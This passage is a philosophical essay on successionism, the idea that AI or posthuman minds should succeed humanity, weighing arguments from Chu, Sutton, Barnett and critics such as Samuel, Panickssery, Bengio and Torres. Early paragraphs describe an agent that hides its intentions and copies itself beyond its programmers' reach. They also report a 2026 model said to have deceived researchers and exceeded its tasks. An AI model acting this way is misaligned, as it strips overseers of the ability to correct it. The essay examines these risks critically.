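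The other failure can happen even when the reward is right, because an agent of this kind judges its plans by its own learned estimate of value, which can be wrong in situations it has never encountered. Programmers usually deal with this by watching for bad behaviour and correcting it, but that is too late if the agent's plan is to copy itself beyond their reach. A capable agent could also foresee the correction and hide its intentions until the programmers could no longer stop it.

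Byrnes thinks some reward system would probably create an AI that cares about people who produce nothing, but that nobody, himself included, yet knows how to write such a system. Capable minds can care in this way, since people could take everything from their retired parents and mostly don't, because they like having them around. He is less worried about language models, which pick up many of their habits from human writing. Sutton wants successors that don't get their habits this way, and these have the least reason to turn out kind by default.

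Matthew Barnett, who co-founded an AI company, replies most directly to these arguments. He argues that even unaligned AIs would probably be conscious and share many human social and moral concepts. He sees little reason to think such minds deserve life and liberty less than people do, and he considers it largely arbitrary to prefer human values over AI values. He also doesn't expect any single AI to be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments. He thinks unaligned AIs would instead seek legal rights, take jobs and trade with people, much as genetically enhanced humans might.

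If Barnett is right, an ordinary failure of alignment would produce AIs that are something like immigrants with unusual opinions, and the galaxies full of puppet shows would be very unlikely. But an AI could share our concepts without caring about them, just as a con artist can understand honesty without valuing it. And Barnett's evidence that alignment may be fairly easy comes from GPT-4, a language model trained on human text, so it gives little reason to expect the same of the kind of agents Sutton has in mind.

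A recent case suggests that developers cannot always instil the values they intend. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model tried to deceive researchers in internal tests and acted beyond the tasks they assigned. OpenAI had expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told reporters that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (NPR, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*, 2026). OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence in finishing tasks against its unauthorised behaviour.

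This counts against the idea that AI systems gain good values as they become more capable. It is also mildly encouraging, because testing revealed the problem before the model's public release. Testing would be much less useful against the agent Byrnes describes, which behaves well as long as anyone can still correct it.

### An illustrative calculation

To see how the two questions combine, suppose a good successor is worth 100 points, a future that humans run forever is worth 40, and an empty successor, with no consciousness or anything else of value, is worth 0. These scores favor successionists, because they make a good successor two and a half times as valuable as a future run by humans.

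If *p* is the chance that the successor turns out good, handing over control is worth 100 × *p* on average, which beats keeping control only if *p* is more than 40%. Suppose *p* is 50% today and ten years of alignment work would raise it to 80%.

| Choice | Calculation | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep human control forever | 40 | 40 |
| Hand over now | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 | 50 |
| Hand over after ten years' work | 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 | 80 |

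Handing over now is better than never handing over, so a successionist choosing only between those two options would go ahead. Waiting is better than both, with a gain of 30 points before subtracting any losses from delay. Someone who fully agrees with Chu about the worth of Cosmic Beings can therefore agree with Yudkowsky and Soares about what to do this decade.

Better tests would help even if nobody learned to build better successors. Suppose that after ten years the chance of a good successor were still 50%, but people could tell a good one from an empty one with certainty. They would hand over control only to a good one, so the outcome would average (0.5 × 100) + (0.5 × 40), or 70 points, which is 20 more than handing over now. This gain depends on people still having the power to refuse.

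The scores matter as much as the chances. Barnett would not score an ordinary unaligned AI at 0. If it were worth 30, handing over would beat permanent human control whenever the chance of a good successor was above about 14%. If it were worth more than 40, handing over would be better whatever the chance. Someone who valued a human-run future at 90 and a bad successor at 0 would want a chance above 90%. A successor that killed everyone might be worth much less than nothing. If it were worth minus 100 and human control were still worth 40, the threshold would be 70%.

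### What would waiting cost?

Chu argues for haste because a meteor could end self-conscious life while people hesitate. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall, 2019) estimates how large the natural danger could be. *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes had a one in 14,000 chance of ending the species each year, the odds of lasting that long would be less than one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. The paper concludes that the risk is probably below one in 87,000 a year, and the longer record of the genus *Homo* suggests a figure below one in 870,000.

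Even at one in 14,000 a year, the risk of natural extinction during a ten-year wait would be only about 0.07%. In the example, that would subtract less than a tenth of a point from a gain of 30. At that rate, people would have to wait about 6,600 years for the added risk to cancel the gain. Chu's argument is much stronger over very long periods. At one in 870,000 a year, the chance of extinction within a million years would be about two in three. That is a good reason to spread minds beyond the Earth eventually, but it gives almost no reason to hurry.

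The estimate covers only natural dangers. Humanity's long survival is weak evidence about the risk from nuclear war and engineered diseases because they are so new, and they could make waiting more dangerous. They would cancel the whole gain in the example if they had about a 37% chance of ending humanity within the ten years.

Barnett gives substantial weight to the lives of people who will die waiting for cures that advanced AI might have found. No estimate of extinction risk includes these deaths. He would not accept a 40-percentage-point rise in the chance of human extinction even to cure ageing, but he thinks the real trade-off favours developing AI quickly. Aguirre expects AI tools to transform medicine without becoming autonomous superintelligences. If he is right, building successors later need not delay most of the cures.

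## What moral and political objections do critics raise?

Scoring a good successor at 100 points and a human future at 40 assumes that both belong on one scale. Some critics of successionism deny that such a scale exists. Others object that successionists would use it to override people's attachment to their own kind, decide for billions who have not agreed, or announce that the matter is already settled. Most of these critics were answering Sutton, Page or Faggella, and few had Chu in mind.

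### Valuable to whom?

The journalist Sigal Samuel attended Faggella's New York symposium and described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella urged the audience to ask "the cosmic questions" and not to tie morality forever to "23 chromosomes." Samuel replies that nobody can see value from the cosmos's standpoint. Value is "always value to someone," she writes, and "we're valuable to us."

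On a modest reading, Samuel's claim means that nothing matters unless there is a mind for it to matter to. Chu can agree, since he wants to save self-conscious life and would not be satisfied with a universe of marvels that nobody experienced. But Samuel also means that when two kinds of mind each value themselves, no neutral judge can rank one above the other. This directly conflicts with Chu's claim that Cosmic Beings are higher than people.

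Chu uses the creative power at work in cosmic evolution as his standard of value, which exposes him to an older objection. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that facts about what is do not by themselves establish what ought to be. Thomas Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, made a similar argument about evolution in an 1893 lecture, saying that moral progress depends on combating the cosmic process, not imitating it. Evolution produced smallpox as well as the people who eradicated it. Even if 14 billion years of cosmic history do lead to Cosmic Beings, people would still need a separate reason to welcome them.

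Some successionists judge worth by a single trend in evolution. Truthdig quotes the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who finds "beauty, grandeur, and greatness" in playing a small part in the universe's movement towards higher complexity. But one standard mathematical measure of complexity, the length of the shortest program that could produce a thing, is highest for random noise, so anyone who simply wanted to maximise it would have to prefer an hour of static to an hour of Mozart. People who admire complexity presumably mean the kinds they find interesting or beautiful, which makes their own judgement the real standard. Chu's standard of creativity has the same weakness, since a mind could put endless creativity into weapons.

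Chu can fall back on his Nietzschean view that people choose their goals, and offer cosmic creativity as one worth choosing. But then people who care more about humanity than about Cosmic Beings would not be mistaken, and Chu could not claim that they have a duty to create a successor.

Chu could also reply that Cosmic Beings would be "someone," and that their lives would be valuable to them. People already make sacrifices for generations who do not exist yet. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks only present people count. It helps less in deciding whether to create Cosmic Beings, because people who plan for future generations usually assume those generations will exist anyway.

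Samuel does not want to preserve humanity exactly as it is. She quotes Pope Leo's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, which calls on people "to remain profoundly human," but finds this not enough of a guide because humans have always changed. Farming, for example, changed people's diet, which reshaped their jaws. She and Chu agree that people have to decide what to become, but disagree about whether they can look to the cosmos for guidance.

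### A Baptist reading of Chu

Chu's use of the Bible invites a religious reply, and Lee (2021) gives one in *Born Human Again*, a doctoral dissertation at the Southern Baptist Theological Seminary. Lee calls Chu a "cosmic" transhumanist, meaning someone who believes the universe is good in itself and will turn out to have a reason for existing. "Anthropic" transhumanists believe instead that people create whatever meaning there is.

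Lee asks who gives cosmic evolution its happy ending, and who will be there to see that it is good. He considers three possible answers:

- People create the meaning. The cosmic story then rests on human choices, with the same problems as anthropic transhumanism.
- A benevolent creator supplies it. Most transhumanists reject such a creator.
- The universe wakes up and comes to understand itself through beings that it has produced. Lee attributes this answer to Chu and Kurzweil, and asks how meaning could emerge from a random process that began with none.

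Chu could say that meaning emerged from matter, as life did. That might explain how Cosmic Beings came to find the universe meaningful, but would not show that they were right. Lee also points out that if only Cosmic Beings can fully grasp the purpose of existence, human values are "at best temporarily instrumental." This is a serious difficulty even for readers who do not share Lee's theology, because Chu is asking people to take large risks for an end whose worth they cannot yet check.

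Lee directs his more general Christian answer at Christians who favour enhancement, but it also contradicts Chu. Chu thinks people resemble God by creating, and so honour him by making greater minds, whereas Lee thinks being made in God's image sets human beings apart as a kind with its own dignity. Lee adds that Christ already has human nature in its perfect form, so trying to improve on it with technology would be audacious. He holds that people become like God again in a way that is "spiritual, not technological," and only with God's help.

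Lee's objection won't trouble atheists, but it matters to Chu because he hopes to win over believers, and those who accept it cannot argue from creativity to Cosmic Beings. Not all believers side with Lee, though. The Christian Transhumanist Association, for example, recommends Chu's book.

Samuel has a different worry about religion. On the podcast The Gray Area, she and host Sean Illing discussed how successionism borrows old ideas of salvation and transcendence, and why worshipping AI is dangerous. Chu borrows these ideas openly, so pointing this out does little to weaken his position. The danger of worship is more relevant, because people who revere a being are less likely to notice if it turns out badly.

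### Preferring one's own kind

According to Truthdig, the philosopher Derek Shiller has argued that humanity should engineer its own extinction so that artificial creatures with better lives can use the planet's resources. The AI researcher Nina Panickssery rejects this kind of reasoning because she prefers her own kind, much as she prefers her own family. She would not have her relatives killed or sterilised to make room for smarter, kinder and happier strangers, and she does not think she must first prove that her relatives are better. She likewise does not claim that humans are superior, and she concedes that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that required biological humans.

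Panickssery, who is answering successionists in general, accepts the long process that led from apes to humans and would accept a similar one in future if each generation endorsed the next. She contrasts this with a hypothetical in which chimpanzees farm llamas for meat, and the llamas gradually become brilliant and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. Better minds end up in control of the Earth in both cases, but the farming chimpanzees leave no descendants.

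Her test separates futures that Chu groups together. She might not object if people slowly turned themselves into Cosmic Beings. She is unsure whether she would edit her own genes, one at a time, until she became her remote descendant, but she leans towards yes if she could reflect on every step. She would object if a laboratory built Cosmic Beings and humanity then died out, however magnificent the beings were.

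The obvious reply is that preferring humanity is prejudice. People have also sincerely preferred their own race, and having biological roots does not justify a preference. Humans may also have an inborn urge to hurt their rivals, which they work hard to restrain. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded effective accelerationism, a movement for developing AI as fast as possible, offers another reply. Truthdig quotes him as saying that people favour their family, tribe, nation and "team human," but that a team has "no guarantee that you always win." This gives people a reason to expect defeat but does not show that they should want it.

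The charge of prejudice is harder to dismiss, but favouring one's own is different from harming others. A mother may pay for her son's education and not for his classmate's, but she may not poison the classmate. Racism wrongs people who exist, whereas if nobody creates Cosmic Beings, none will exist to suffer from the decision. Some philosophers would still count it as a loss if beings who would have enjoyed their lives were never created. And once conscious AIs exist, people could use a preference for humans to excuse cruelty towards them. Panickssery's argument is therefore a much better case for not creating successors than for mistreating existing ones.

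Another reply is that Panickssery's view lets the strong do as they like. If every group may pursue its own preferences without justifying them, AI developers may build successors and the successors may take the planet. Panickssery can avoid this by adding that everyone should respect other people's lives and their attachment to their own families, and she hopes people can agree on a right to such attachments. But that rule is impartial, so her argument cannot rest on partiality alone.

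Moravec and Sutton would say that AIs can be family. People can love adopted children who do not share their genes, and perhaps they could come to love an artificial mind in the same way, though they would probably want to meet it before leaving it the world. Chu asks for more when he tells people to be faithful to cosmic creativity, because this means putting an abstraction ahead of their grandchildren. They can refuse without being irrational, so people may choose to follow Chu's ideal, but humanity has no duty to do so.

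### Who agreed to this?

Unlike most other objections, the one about consent responded to Chu's own book. Zimmerman predicted that some readers would refuse to make Cosmic Beings a goal without the informed consent of the billions whose lives the project might change, perhaps for the worse. Chu's appeal to elites strengthens this objection.

Chu comes closest to replying when he argues against the precautionary principle, saying that waiting until the dangers are settled would have blocked many valuable inventions. This has some force as a reply about risk, but the record is bound to look encouraging, because nobody would be alive to examine it if an invention had wiped out humanity.

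The argument about precaution doesn't answer the objection about consent, because it addresses how dangerous something is rather than who gets to decide. For example, a surgeon needs the patient's permission even if the operation almost always succeeds.

A better answer from Chu would be that nobody held a world vote on electricity, and that people would never build anything if a single objector could veto a technology. A ban would also bind those who want to transcend their biology and never agreed to stay as they are. These points show that consent cannot mean unanimity. But people kept the power to regulate or abandon electricity, and they might have no such power over beings far more intelligent than themselves. A choice that could end everyone's ability to choose again needs wider agreement than an ordinary invention does, and conversations among scientists and financiers cannot supply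 that agreement.

Samuel's report from the symposium shows how the problem might look in practice. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist proposed letting AI work out how to merge with humans and then taking it "off the leash," and said that only a select group of people would make it to the next stage of evolution. Samuel also argues that successionists are gaining political power, and that several of their wealthy supporters hope to escape democratic government by founding colonies in space or private cities on Earth. She does not connect Chu with those plans. He tries to appeal to both left and right, but has no proposal for giving the majority a say.

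Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, would make it a crime to work towards AI systems that could overpower humans and that have their own self-interest by design, just as countries have criminalized human cloning. In *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity's Future"*, the journalist Garrison Lovely asked him in 2023 about Page's charge of speciesism. Bengio said that Sutton had made the same arguments and that they gave him "the creeps." He called it "playing dice with humanity's future" to build machines that are superior to people and care only about their own wants.

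Bengio thinks solving alignment would not remove this danger, because a small minority could still choose to build independent machines. He did not mention Chu, but his ban would cover Cosmic Beings if they were AI systems with their own interests and the power to overrule people. It would not obviously cover humans who enhanced themselves. Two years later, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that he was still warning about machines with their own "preservation goals".

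There is little sign that the public has agreed to take this risk. Truthdig cites a survey in which 55% of Americans were very or somewhat worried that advanced AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. In the 2023 interview, Lovely mentioned other polling in which large majorities of Americans opposed creating superintelligence. These results don't show what people would think of a gradual, voluntary transition, but a successionist could hardly cite them as evidence of consent.

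The consent objection does not, however, justify a permanent ban. People who have not agreed to a successor have good reason to keep control now, but a permanent ban would also bind later generations, who might want something else. Aguirre's proposal avoids this by leaving humanity free to choose successors later.

The objection about consent is the most damaging to Chu's version of successionism, because it applies even if he is right about the worth of Cosmic Beings. He could answer much of it by making broad public agreement a condition of the project, but the project would then lose the urgency he wants.

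### If it is coming anyway

Sutton can try to avoid the question of consent by arguing that succession is inevitable and so needs no one's permission. In Truthdig, the philosopher Émile Torres quotes him as saying that AIs might "displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist" succession. Torres sees this as politically dangerous. Most philosophical pessimists and radical environmentalists who favour human extinction, Torres notes, insist that it be voluntary. Successionists who appeal to inevitability do not have to make that demand, because they can treat any protest as futile.

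Even if Sutton's four claims make succession likely, they do not make it good. Everyone dies, but people still treat diseases and punish murder. Succession could also come in ten years or a thousand, through enhanced humans or machines, with people's agreement or by force. Suppose it has a 90% chance of happening whatever anyone does, and careful work could raise the chance that it goes well from 50% to 60%. That work would raise the overall chance of a good succession by nine percentage points.

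Sutton accepts that succession might go well or badly, so people have reason to fight for a good outcome even if they cannot stop succession itself. He could answer that resistance wastes effort and provokes conflict, which would be sensible advice if people could not influence the outcome.

Chu is much less open to this criticism because he refuses to call Cosmic Beings a destiny, and his fear of what such talk can excuse is close to Torres's complaint. His argument is weaker when he warns that people will lose their economic role anyway if they do not start making successors. That might be a reason to prepare for powerful machines or to restrain the companies building them, but it is not a reason to prefer creating Cosmic Beings to either of those.

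Torres also objects that some transhumanists and longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, define "humanity" to include its posthuman descendants. This lets them say they oppose human extinction while accepting the disappearance of *Homo sapiens*. Chu is fairly open about this, since he describes humankind as a stage on the way to something else. But his argument from meteors begins with a danger to people and ends with a plan to save self-conscious life, which might no longer include humans.

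Torres opposes any posthuman beings replacing or marginalising humans within the next few centuries or millennia, and counts even Musk's plan to merge brains with AI as a form of extinctionism. This objection is broader than the complaint about force, because a person who freely alters her own brain has not imposed extinction on anyone, unless those who alter themselves later push everyone else aside. Moravec tried to prevent that by requiring them to leave the Earth, but Chu has no comparable safeguard.
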